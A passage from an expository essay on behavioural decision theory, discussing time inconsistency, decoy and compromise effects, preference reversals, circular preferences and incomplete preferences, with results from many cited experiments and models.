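U = β × (u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …) + (1 − β) × u₀

which combines a component that discounts in the standard way with one that cares only about the present. With a β of 0.75, the standard component has three quarters of the weight. Models of a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer develop this idea further.

Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv concluded from results like these that a group whose members have different discount factors must make inconsistent decisions unless one member dictates them. Millner and Heal reply in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (2018) that this is true only if the members' weights stay the same. If the group multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every day, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, it keeps to its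 plans.

The same method works for the components of one person. By day 2 the patient component's weight has been multiplied by 0.81 and the impatient one's by 0.25, so their shares are about 76% and 24%. The 13 units due the next day are now worth 13 × (0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.5), or about 10.5, and she waits for them as planned. The inconsistency therefore came from a combination rule that restored equal weights each day, not from having two components.

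Millner and Heal defend the changing weights with a story about twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who share an inheritance equally at 60. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her half. A planner who gave the sisters equal weight again would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, who has already enjoyed spending her own share. Most people would find that unfair, and changing the weights prevents it.

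The inheritance gives the twins a natural starting date, but the components of one person have no obvious one. The rule also makes the person steadily more patient. After ten days, the impatient component has less than 1% of the weight. In the rewritten present-bias formula, the component that cares only about the present has a discount factor of zero, so it would lose all its weight after one day and she would never be present-biased again. Changing the weights may work well for a family trust, but it does not describe the people in Amsterdam who abandoned their choice of fruit.

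### Writing hunger into the utility function

A defender of the single-objective model can let utility depend on a person's state as well as on what she consumes. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, write this as u(c, s), where c is consumption and s is her state, such as hunger. The state can also include age. A woman of 25 may love loud concerts and expect to prefer gardening at 70. If she saves for a house with a garden, one utility function describes her choices at both ages, because she already takes her later tastes into account.

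This function explains why people who expected to be hungry planned more unhealthy snacks. It does not explain why their hunger at the time of planning mattered, because s is the state in which they would eat the snack. Loewenstein and colleagues attribute this to a mistake they call projection bias. A person in state s′ who is trying to predict her utility in state s arrives at

(1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

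where α (alpha) is 0 if she predicts correctly and 1 if she assumes that her tastes will stay as they are now. With this addition, the single function survives. The person has one set of wants but predicts them badly.

Projection bias cannot explain why people changed their choices when they were equally hungry, or equally full, on both occasions. They could predict their later tastes correctly by assuming that nothing would change. Of the 37 people who planned to eat fruit while full and were full again a week later, 62% switched to an unhealthy snack. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. The smokers know exactly how strong the craving is, but they demand self-control only from their future selves.

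A more ingenious defence, from Strack and Taubinsky's *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (2026), is that people may learn something between planning and eating that the experimenter cannot see. In their example, a person has a 20% chance of feeling gorged when the snack arrives, in which case the unhealthy snack is 5 units worse for her than the healthy one. Otherwise it is 1 unit better. If she does not know how she will feel when she plans, the unhealthy snack is worse on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2). She therefore plans to have the healthy snack, but usually prefers the unhealthy one when it arrives.

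If 38% of people are in this position and the other 62% already know how they will feel, about 50% will plan to have fruit and 20% will eat it. About 30% will switch from fruit to an unhealthy snack, and nobody will switch the other way. This is close to what happened in Amsterdam, even though everyone in the example maximises the same time-consistent function and predicts correctly.

Strack and Taubinsky prove that this kind of explanation can fit a very wide range of choices. For a choice between two snacks, it is ruled out only if a person prefers one in advance and then prefers the other every time she chooses on the spot. The same holds for options arranged along a line, where each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. The Amsterdam experiment does not show such a complete reversal, because roughly three in ten of those who planned to have fruit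 kept to their plan.

The defence is logically sound but requires strong assumptions. The occasional dislike of chocolate must be five times as strong as the usual liking for it, and most people must know a week ahead whether they will feel gorged. The defence also gives no general reason why surprises so often favour the more immediate pleasure. Hidden changes in taste could just as easily make people plan to eat chocolate and then choose fruit. Strack and Taubinsky themselves doubt it is a coincidence that reversals in most studies favour immediate gratification.

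They also describe a better test, which uses something whose value should not change between the two dates, such as money to be paid a year later. An experimenter can ask people how much of this money they would want for an hour of tedious work, first a week ahead and then on the day. Surprises will lead some people to ask for more and others for less, but the average should stay the same if people predict correctly. Present bias should raise the average by a factor of 1/β, because the work is now immediate and the money is not. With a β of 0.75, people who asked for $30 in advance would ask for $40 on average on the day.

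The defence also does not easily explain why people deliberately restrict their own future choices. Someone who maximises one function and expects to learn more later should want to keep her options open, unless resisting temptation is unpleasant. Yet Halevy cites one study in which 35% of people accepted a pay scheme that committed them in advance, and another in which 11% opened a savings account that committed them to give up smoking. Strack and Taubinsky caution that some people sign up to such schemes by mistake, while others who would benefit stay out because they value flexibility.

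Suppose the person with the alarm clock puts it on the far side of the room. In the evening she knows how sleepy she will be at six, and she still wants to get up then. At six she is exactly as sleepy as she expected, but she wants to stay in bed. The function u(c, s) assigns one number to getting up while sleepy and another to staying in bed while sleepy, so their ranking cannot change between evening and morning unless a theorist adds the hour at which she chooses to the function.

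## Choices that depend on the menu and the question

The person with the alarm clock changes her mind as the night passes, but people can also reverse a choice within minutes when someone adds an option or asks the same question differently. Adding a product that is inferior to a similar one can make the better one more popular. People who choose one gamble over another often put a higher price on the one they turned down.

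### A third beer

Suppose a shop sells two beers. One costs $1.80 for a six-pack and has a quality rating of 50 out of 100. The other costs $2.60 and is rated 70. Either could be a sensible purchase, depending on how much the customer cares about quality. The shop then adds a third beer, which costs $1.80 and is rated 40. Nobody has a reason to buy it, because the first beer is better and costs the same. The $2.60 beer is also better than the third, but it costs more.

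The third beer is a decoy. The option that clearly beats it, here the first beer, is the target, and the remaining option is the competitor. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices like this one in six categories: beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, camera film and television sets. Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The students chose the decoy only about 2% of the time.

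The effect was smaller when the researchers compared the same students' choices with and without the decoys. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the targets' share fell from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers.

### Why chance cannot explain it

In a random utility model, a person's utility function varies randomly from one choice to the next. A customer might care more about quality on some days and more about price on others. Such models allow much inconsistency, including different choices from the same menu. Many of them also allow a new option to take more sales from some existing options than from others. A second cheap beer, almost identical to the first, could take half of the first beer's sales and none of the better beer's.

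No random utility model allows a new option to raise another option's share, though. Suppose the customer visits the shop 100 times, and her utility function puts the $1.80 beer above the $2.60 beer on 45 of those visits. After the decoy arrives, she buys the $1.80 beer only when it has more utility than both of the others. Those visits must be among the 45 on which it already beat the $2.60 beer, so its share can fall but cannot rise above 45%. This condition is called regularity:

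P(x from menu A) ≥ P(x from menu B), whenever B contains everything in A

The same argument applies to 100 customers who each have one fixed ranking. The decoy effect is therefore more damaging than ordinary inconsistency. It rules out both a single utility function with random errors and any random mixture of utility functions whose probabilities are the same for every menu.

### Where the effect survives

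In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Frederick, Lee and Baskin questioned whether decoys matter outside the laboratory, because nearly all the earlier experiments had described every attribute with a number. In one of their 38 studies, people chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, and the decoy was a 28% chance of $30. Some saw the odds as percentages and others as the shaded part of a wheel. In another, people choosing between televisions saw either a rating of the picture quality or a sample picture.

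In both studies, the decoy worked when people saw numbers but not when they saw images. Overall, Frederick and colleagues found the effect in four of five tests that used only numbers, in two of five that added a picture or a description to the numbers, and in none of 27 in which people could see, taste or touch at least one of the attributes. They also failed to reproduce several well-known results. In an earlier experiment with 59 MBA students, adding a print-only subscription to the options raised the share who chose a print and web subscription, offered at the same price, from 43% to 72%. When Frederick and colleagues offered the same subscriptions to 256 picnickers, the share went from 26% to 23%.

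Pictures themselves may not prevent decoy effects. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, found strong decoy effects with pictures that showed amounts. They asked people to imagine buying olive oil in a small bottle or a bigger, more expensive one. The decoy bottle had the same size and price as one of these but contained less oil. The effect reversed when the options differed in kind rather than amount. In one such experiment, people chose between two arrow signs in different colours, and the decoy was a misshapen arrow in the same colours as one of them.

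| Options | Study | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, odds as percentages | Frederick and colleagues | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles, odds on a wheel | Frederick and colleagues | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions, quality as a rating | Frederick and colleagues | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions, quality as a picture | Frederick and colleagues | 53% | 35% |
| Pictures of oil bottles (big bottle as target) | Brendl and colleagues | 42.5% | 69.9% |
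| Pictures of arrow signs | Brendl and colleagues | 40.3% | 31.5% |

Choices among the arrow signs also violate regularity. The competitor's share rose from 59.7% to 68.5% when the decoy, a misshapen arrow, appeared, which no random utility model allows. Only two of the more than 1,200 people who saw the decoy chose it, so almost all of the share the target lost went to the competitor.

The percentage gambles also help to answer a possible defence of the single-objective model, that decoys might change choices by giving people information. The diner changed his order because he learned something about the kitchen from the frog's legs. Similarly, a customer who does not know whether 20 points of quality is a big difference could use the other beers as a guide. But people already know what $12 and $33 are worth to them, and they learn nothing more about either sum from a chance of winning $30.

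Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) had their design reviewed before collecting data for *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. They asked 2,293 people to choose between versions of six products, showing the versions as numbers or bar graphs, in two layouts and in every possible order. The attraction effect appeared in 23 of the 24 combinations, and people chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor. The effect was weaker with graphs, and weakest when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy.

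This result compares three-option menus with each other, but it still implies a violation of regularity. Each of a product's two main versions was the target in turn. In earlier experiments, people chose the decoy 5 to 10% of the time. If they chose it 10% of the time here, the target's average share was 60% of the remaining 90%, or 54%. The two versions' shares as targets therefore add up to about 108%. Without a decoy, their shares would add up to 100%, so adding the decoy must have raised at least one of them.

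In real shops the effect seems to be small. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They reconstructed each menu from what customers had bought in the same shop on the same day, and measured quality by online ratings. They looked at pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other better. When one of the pair was both cheaper and better than the average of the other wines available, customers' preference shifted towards it by roughly 1%. Shops that stock different wines may also have different customers, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

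The decoy effect is therefore real but depends heavily on how the options are presented. It is most reliable when the options differ in amounts that people can easily compare, and when the decoy is obviously worse than the target and shown beside it.

The compromise effect is a related pattern that can occur without an inferior option. If the shop adds a $3.40 beer with a rating of 90, the $2.60 beer becomes the middle choice and tends to gain customers relative to the $1.80 beer. Random variation in tastes would more naturally produce the opposite, because the new beer should appeal mainly to people who would otherwise have bought the $2.60 one. But the compromise effect need not violate regularity, since the middle beer's share can fall even as it gains customers relative to the cheapest one.

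### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Suppose someone can choose between an 80% chance of 10 euros and a 20% chance of 40 euros. Both bets pay 8 euros on average. Many people choose the first bet. But when a researcher asks for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they often name a higher price for the second, such as 9 euros for the second and 7 for the first.

These answers form a cycle if each price is the amount of money the person finds exactly as good as the bet. She prefers the likely prize to the long shot, which she finds as good as 9 euros. She prefers 9 euros to 7, and she finds 7 euros as good as the likely prize. She would therefore have to prefer the likely prize to itself.

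The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described these preference reversals in 1968 and 1971. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make them disappear, partly by paying people real money according to their answers, but the reversals persisted. *Preference Reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Granic and Wagner, 2016) reports that in most experiments, people price the long shot higher 40 to 80% of the time when they choose the likely prize, but price the likely prize higher only 5 to 30% of the time when they choose the long shot. If the reversals were just careless mistakes, the two rates should be similar.

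Researchers often use a payment method that gives people a reason to state their true price. A computer draws a random offer, and the person sells the bet for that amount if it is at least her stated price. Otherwise she plays the bet. If she values the bet at 8 euros but asks for 12, she loses out when the offer is 10, because she keeps a bet she would rather have sold. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found the usual preference reversals with this method. They also found them when people instead played whichever of two randomly picked bets they had priced higher, so that only the order of the prices mattered.

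Their explanation combines noise with overpricing. The prices people give are imprecise, so people can easily rank two almost equally attractive bets in the wrong order. They also tend to overprice long shots, perhaps because a question about euros draws their attention to the largest number of euros. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this by timing the choices. If noise causes reversals, most reversals should involve bets that are almost equally attractive, and choosing between such bets takes longer. In an experiment with 141 students, those who chose the likely prize took longer when they had priced the long shot higher. The evidence was less consistent for the opposite reversal, in which students chose the long shot but priced the likely prize higher.

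In a second experiment with 215 students, one group ranked the bets without mentioning prices. The usual reversals became rare, but choices that conflicted with the rankings were still slower. This suggests that noise produces some reversals of both kinds and that overpricing makes one kind much more common. Without prices, the opposite reversal was more common. That may also be due to noise, because the students took the likely prize in about two thirds of their choices, and their choices of the long shot were probably closer decisions.

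This gives some support to the single-objective model. A person may have one ranking of bets, which her choices reveal fairly well and the prices she gives them distort. But an observer who had only the prices would often think she preferred the long shot.

### How shifting weights reverse a choice

Decoy effects and preference reversals can both occur if people judge each attribute the same way throughout but change how much weight they give it. The $2.60 beer costs 80 cents more than the $1.80 beer and has 20 more points of quality. If a customer values each point at 4.4 cents, the extra quality is worth 88 cents to her and she buys the better beer. The decoy widens the range of quality on offer from 20 points to 30, which may make a 20-point difference seem less important. If she now values each point at only 3.5 cents, the extra quality is worth 70 cents and she buys the cheaper beer.

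Suppose a person scores each bet's chance of winning and its prize out of 10, then takes a weighted average of the two scores. She gives the chance 60% of the weight when she chooses between bets, but only 40% when she names a price, because she is then thinking more about money.

| Bet | Score for chance | Score for prize | Average when choosing | Average when pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 10 euros | 8 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
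| 20% chance of 40 euros | 2 | 10 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

The likely prize comes first when she chooses and the long shot when she names a price, although none of her scores has changed.

To predict choices, a model needs a rule for how the menu sets the weights. Huber and colleagues tested decoys with quality ratings of 30 and 40. If only the range of quality mattered, the decoy rated 30 should have helped the target more, but each added about 13 points to the target's share. Decoys that did not widen the range of either attribute added only 4 points. Range therefore seems to matter, but the effect does not simply grow with it.

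Another possible rule is that people compare options in pairs and give more weight to comparisons between similar ones. The $1.80 beer and the decoy are the most similar pair on the menu, so the beer gains from easily beating the decoy. Hasan and colleagues suggest that people may also give more weight to comparisons between options that are next to each other, which would explain why the order of the display matters. Shifting weights might also explain some of the decoys that backfire. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* considers menus on which all three options score extremely well on one attribute. People may then decide mainly on the other, where the competitor is ahead.

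In a multicomponent model of the beer example, one component ranks the beers by price and another by quality. Adding the decoy changes how much influence each component has, but not how either one ranks the original two beers. The rule for combining the components must therefore depend on the menu. If each choice followed one component selected at random, with the same probabilities for every menu, the result would be a random utility model, and a decoy could never raise the target's share.

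### Preferences made on the spot

Slovic later argued for a more radical interpretation, that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. If so, there may be no stable components for a rule to combine. A person who has never decided what quality is worth to her will work out an answer from whatever the question brings to mind, and asking in a different way may lead her to a different answer.

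Some evidence fits this view well. Even without a decoy, 21% of people in the gamble study chose the riskier bet when they saw percentages, and 34% did when they saw a wheel. The wheel may have made a 28% chance look bigger than it is, but earlier questions can also affect how people choose. In Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' second experiment, students who had ranked the bets without thinking about prices took a median of 9.6 seconds over each later choice, while students who had priced the bets took 13.4 seconds over the same choices. Other psychologists have found that people rate an option more highly after choosing it, so choices may partly create the preferences they seem to reveal.

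But people do not construct all their preferences from nothing. When the students in the 1982 experiment chose again two weeks later, without the decoy, they made the same choice 78% of the time. Picking at random between the two remaining options would have produced the same choice only about half the time. Some students may have remembered their earlier answers, but memory cannot easily explain why most students in Dembo and colleagues' experiment chose so consistently across different budgets.

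People also agree almost unanimously that a better beer is preferable at the same price, judging by how rarely they choose decoys. But they may not have a settled rate of exchange between quality and money. In a multicomponent model, that rate changes from menu to menu according to a rule. If people instead construct the rate afresh each time, a rule that fits their past choices may fail when the format changes. Researchers can test this by estimating a rule from one set of menus and using it to predict choices from another. For example, a rule estimated from numerical decoys would wrongly predict that a misshapen arrow makes the target sign more popular.

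## Preferences that run in a circle

A decoy changes a choice by changing the menu, but choices can also fail to fit any ranking when someone only ever sees two options at a time. She might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a cycle can arise even when each of her components ranks the options consistently.

### Majority rule within one person

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) trace the evidence on cycles back to 1954, when Kenneth May asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary marriage partners, each described by intelligence, looks and wealth. Suppose three candidates compare as follows.

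| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Someone who picks whichever candidate is ahead on more attributes will take A over B, because A is cleverer and richer. She will take B over C, because C is ahead only on wealth, and C over A, because A is ahead only on intelligence. The ranking on each attribute is consistent, so the cycle comes entirely from the rule that combines them. If she gave three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, every candidate would total six and she would be indifferent. A rule that calculates a total for each candidate before comparing them can never produce a cycle, because the totals are ordinary numbers.

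May found a cycle when he combined all his participants' choices, but that alone does not show that any one person's preferences were circular. Three people who each held a different one of the rankings in the table would also choose A over B, B over C and C over A by majority vote.

Circular preferences are usually argued to be irrational because they can cost money. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) explains this with a series of trades. Suppose someone prefers flat A to flat B, C to A, and B to C. If she owns B, she should be willing to pay something to swap it for A, then A for C, then C for B. She ends up with the flat she started with and less money.

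### Small differences that add up

Tversky looked for cycles within one person's choices, using five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky printed the prize on each card as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. He expected that some people comparing neighbouring gambles would ignore the 1/24 difference in the chance of winning and take the bigger prize. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But between a and e, the difference in probability would be too large to ignore, so they would choose e.

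Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose 20 times from each of the ten possible pairs. He then applied what became the usual test, weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a person who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. Six of the eight violated it at least once, always in the direction he had predicted.

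Researchers still disagree about how many of these failures were more than chance. Tversky counted five students. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found an error in his statistics and counted one. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports three, using more accurate methods.

One student described his method almost exactly as Tversky had predicted, but did not think it would lead to inconsistent choices. In a second experiment, on choosing between college applicants, a student who saw that his choices ran in a circle said he must have made a mistake. When Tversky explained the rule that would produce such cycles, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

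Tversky thought people behaved similarly outside the laboratory. In his example, a man plans to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. Power steering costs only $78 more, so he adds it, then a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64. He keeps adding extras until the price reaches $2,593, then realises he would rather have the simple car than pay $504 for them. Most shoppers never discover such a cycle, because they don't go back to options they have rejected.

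### A function of two options

No utility function can describe a cycle, but a function of two options can. Let v(x, y) be the strength of a person's preference for x over y. It is positive if she prefers x and negative if she prefers y, and v(y, x) is always −v(x, y). For someone with a utility function, v(x, y) is simply u(x) − u(y). Cycles are then impossible, because the differences along a chain add up:

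v(a, e) = v(a, b) + v(b, c) + v(c, d) + v(d, e)

If all four terms on the right are positive, v(a, e) must be positive too. In 1974 the economist Wayne Shafer developed a theory of preferences based on v without this restriction.

Tversky's own model builds v from the attributes. The person compares two options on each attribute, converts each difference into an advantage for one of them, and adds up the advantages. Suppose x offers the bigger prize and is d steps away from y in the table of gambles. If the extra money counts for d points and the lower chance of winning counts for d²/3 points against it, then

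v(x, y) = d − d²/3

This formula is only an illustration, but it roughly matches the choices of the first student in Tversky's results.

| Steps apart | v(x, y) | How often the first student took the bigger prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 81% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 65% |
| 3 | 0 | 43% |
| 4 | −1.33 | 15% |

With a utility function, the four steps of 0.67 would add up to 2.67 in favour of gamble a. Here the direct comparison gives −1.33, so the person prefers e. In multicomponent terms, one component ranks the gambles by prize and another by probability, and each ranking is consistent. The cycle arises because probability counts for disproportionately more as the gambles get further apart.

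Tversky proved that this model rules out cycles only under narrow conditions. With three or more attributes, choices are always transitive only if each advantage is proportional to the difference that produces it. With two attributes, the advantages can grow faster or slower than the differences, but both must grow in the same way.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues list several later theories that use a two-argument function. One is regret theory, in which the value of a gamble depends partly on what the person would miss by turning down the alternative. Some methods for training language models also use such functions.

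### The adviser who picks the nearest building

Tversky's students did not choose the same way every time, so perhaps each had a consistent ranking at any given moment but the ranking kept changing. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a student called Jim, who offers his adviser a choice of two places each time they meet. Of the 30 times he offers each pair, she picks the alumni centre (A) over the business library (B) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times.

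She fails the usual test even though she always picks the nearer place. On Mondays she teaches next to A, and the order from nearest to farthest is A, B, C. On Wednesdays she teaches next to B, and the order is B, C, A. On Fridays she teaches next to C, and the order is C, A, B.

These are the same three rankings as in the table of marriage partners. Someone who went by the majority of attributes would use all three rankings in every choice and take A over B every time. Jim's adviser uses one ranking a day, so she takes A over B two thirds of the time.

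Another student, Bob, has an adviser who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 30% of the time. The adviser passes the usual test because he picks A over C 70% of the time, but no mixture of consistent rankings could produce these rates. In such a mixture, he would rank B above A at most 10% of the time and C above B at most 10% of the time. He would therefore rank A above B and B above C at least 80% of the time, which means he would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time, but he picks it only 70% of the time.

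The general condition is the triangle inequality:

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

where P(A, B) is the probability of choosing A over B. For Jim's adviser the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. For Bob's it is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7, or 1.1.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this condition to Tversky's eight students. Six violated it, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, who each chose from three sets of gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, a set with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Of the 54 sets of choices, two violated the condition significantly, both from the same student, and chance alone would produce two or three such violations.

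This is a good defence of transitivity, but it gives up one fixed ranking. A single objective explains the choices of Jim's adviser, who wants to walk as little as possible, and Jim can predict all of them once he knows her timetable. Nobody has found similar information that explains why a student takes the bigger prize on one occasion and the better chance of winning on another. Without such information, a mixture of rankings is a multicomponent model in which chance selects the component.

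### What choice rates can hide

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the usual test is unreliable but argued that the triangle inequality is too. Suppose a person chooses from all three pairs in each of 100 sessions. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 sessions, and the reverse in the other 34. Her preferences are circular in every session, yet she picks A over B 66% of the time, B over C 66% and A over C 34%. These rates satisfy the inequality and are almost identical to the record of Jim's adviser.

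The inequality can also fail for someone whose preferences are consistent and never change. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives the example of a person who always ranks A above B and B above C. She picks the wrong option 10% of the time when choosing between A and B or between B and C, and 30% of the time when choosing between A and C. Her choice rates are the same as those of Bob's adviser.

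Regenwetter and colleagues had also assumed that each choice was independent of the earlier ones. Birnbaum compared the 20 rounds of choices that each of their students made. For 15 of the 18 students, choices tended to be more similar in rounds close together in time than in rounds far apart, which suggests that their preferences drifted during the experiment.

To solve this, he presents each pair twice in a session. He assumes that a person's real preferences stay the same within a session, so she contradicts herself only by mistake. If she makes a mistake with probability e, her two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Someone whose answers differ 18% of the time therefore makes mistakes 10% of the time. Once he has an error rate for each pair, he can estimate how often the preferences behind the answers are circular.

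Birnbaum tested this on 22 people with a design by Butler and Pogrebna, presenting each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. In one of Butler and Pogrebna's sets, gamble X pays £15 two times out of three and £3 otherwise. Gamble Y always pays £10, and gamble Z pays £27 one time in three and £5 otherwise. X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

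Seven of the 22 showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least part of the time, and 14 changed their preferences during the study. But picking the likelier winner does not fully explain circular preferences. When Birnbaum reanalysed Butler and Pogrebna's experiment with 100 people, he estimated that 11% of the preference patterns were cycles in this direction and about 18% were cycles in the opposite direction.

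### Timing the choices

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to separate preferences from mistakes, as the Zurich study of the common-ratio effect did. They extend a method that Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer introduced in *Time Will Tell* (2018) so that it also works for people who have no utility function.

In their model, a person chooses x over y when v(x, y) plus random noise is positive. They assume the noise averages to zero for each pair, and that people choose faster when their preference at that moment is stronger. They do not assume the noise is symmetrical, and lopsided noise can make choice rates misleading. Suppose a person leans towards y by 1 unit on 60% of occasions and towards x by 4 units on 40%. She usually picks y, but on average she prefers x by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 unit. Her response times give a clue to this, because she picks x quickly and y slowly.

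As in Zurich, the researchers infer a preference for x over y only if she picks x at least as often as y within every time limit t:

p(x, y) × F(x, y)(t) ≥ p(y, x) × F(y, x)(t)

where p(x, y) is how often she chooses x and F(x, y)(t) is the share of those choices that she makes within time t. The preference is strict if she picks x more often for at least one limit.

The preferences of Jim's adviser would not count as circular on this test if she preferred the nearer place more strongly the further apart the two places were in the ranking. She picks C over A on Wednesdays and Fridays, when they are one step apart, but A over C on Mondays, when they are two steps apart. Her fastest choices between them would therefore favour A, so the researchers could not infer that she preferred C. The same is true of the other two pairs.

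They applied the method to two earlier experiments with simple gambles. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, 30 people chose 20 times from each of ten pairs while in a brain scanner.

| Result | 60 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles that failed the usual test | 20.56% | 15.42% |
| Failures in which every choice was fast | 54% | 90% |
| Failures that the full timing method confirmed | 19.24% | 39.58% |
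| Circular cases, where the method could infer every preference | 19.24% | 13.83% |

A choice counts as "fast" here if its average time was below the person's median. If mistakes caused the failures, most failures should have included at least one slow choice, because mistakes are most common in close decisions.

The full method is stricter, so the researchers could infer every preference in only about 21% of the possible cycles in the larger experiment and 54% in the smaller one. Failures that the method did not confirm could be either mistakes or real cycles.

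One participant in the scanner chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of repetitions, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%. But the participant также chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60%. The method confirmed all three preferences. This person gave up $25 for a slightly higher probability of winning, but chose the larger amount when the difference was $50. Tversky's students had done the reverse, giving up small amounts of probability for more money until the loss of probability became too big.

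Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain cycles like this one. This follows if their assumptions hold and the measured choice rates and response times are accurate. But a rate of 60% means about 12 choices out of 20, and someone choosing by coin toss would pick a given gamble 12 or more times about a quarter of the time. Speed may also be a poor guide to strength of preference when people use a rule of thumb. A student who looks only at the prizes can decide quickly without caring much which gamble she gets. Even so, this many fast cycles are hard to dismiss as mistakes.

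### How common cycles are

Estimates of how many people have circular preferences vary widely. Birnbaum puts the figure at about 1% in one of his earlier studies, which used gambles like Tversky's. Ranyard and colleagues compared several models on the data from Tversky's experiment and four replications. Models that predict failures of the usual test fitted best for two thirds of the participants for whom they could make predictions. The two figures measure slightly different things, because a model that allows cycles can fit a person's choices best even when mistakes or changing rankings could also have produced them.

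Regenwetter, Birnbaum and Alós-Ferrer all accept that failing the usual test does not prove that someone's preferences are circular. Across the experiments, most people's choices between simple gambles are mostly transitive. Birnbaum thinks the most common pattern in Regenwetter and colleagues' data is a single ranking with occasional mistakes, which is what a single-objective model with random error predicts. A model of people whose preferences drift needs at least a ranking that changes over time. A minority have circular preferences even within a session, which a ranking that changes only between sessions cannot explain, so a model of their choices needs a rule that compares options in pairs.

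## Options a person cannot rank

In the experiments on cycles, people had to choose from every pair of gambles whether or not they had a preference, so their choices may not reflect a ranking. A person's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. No utility function can represent incomplete preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

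### The small-improvement test

Suppose a graduate cannot choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a teacher. Raising the lawyer's salary by €1,000 a year would test whether she is indifferent. If the two careers were equally good to her, she would now choose law, because law with the raise is better than law without it. If she still cannot choose, the careers were not equally good to her, and neither was better than the other.

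In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) distinguishes indifference from the lack of a ranking, which the paper calls a preferential gap. A person who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. But if she cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg.

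The test can mislead if people fail to notice small differences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes someone who has one utility function but can rank two options only if their utilities differ by more than a fixed threshold. A small raise would not settle her choice of career either. But she also could not rank law with the raise above law without it, which most people would find easy.

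Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incomplete preferences. They argue that the results need not make rational choice impossible, and may do so only if the person's preferences are complete. A graduate with complete preferences who failed the test would have to be indifferent between teaching and each version of law while preferring one version to the other, which would make her preferences intransitive. A graduate with incomplete preferences could fail the test without being intransitive.

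### When every function must agree

Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how to represent incomplete preferences with several utility functions instead of one, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok developed the idea in 2004. As Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarise Aumann's theory, a person finds x at least as good as y exactly when

E[u(x)] ≥ E[u(y)] for every function u in her set

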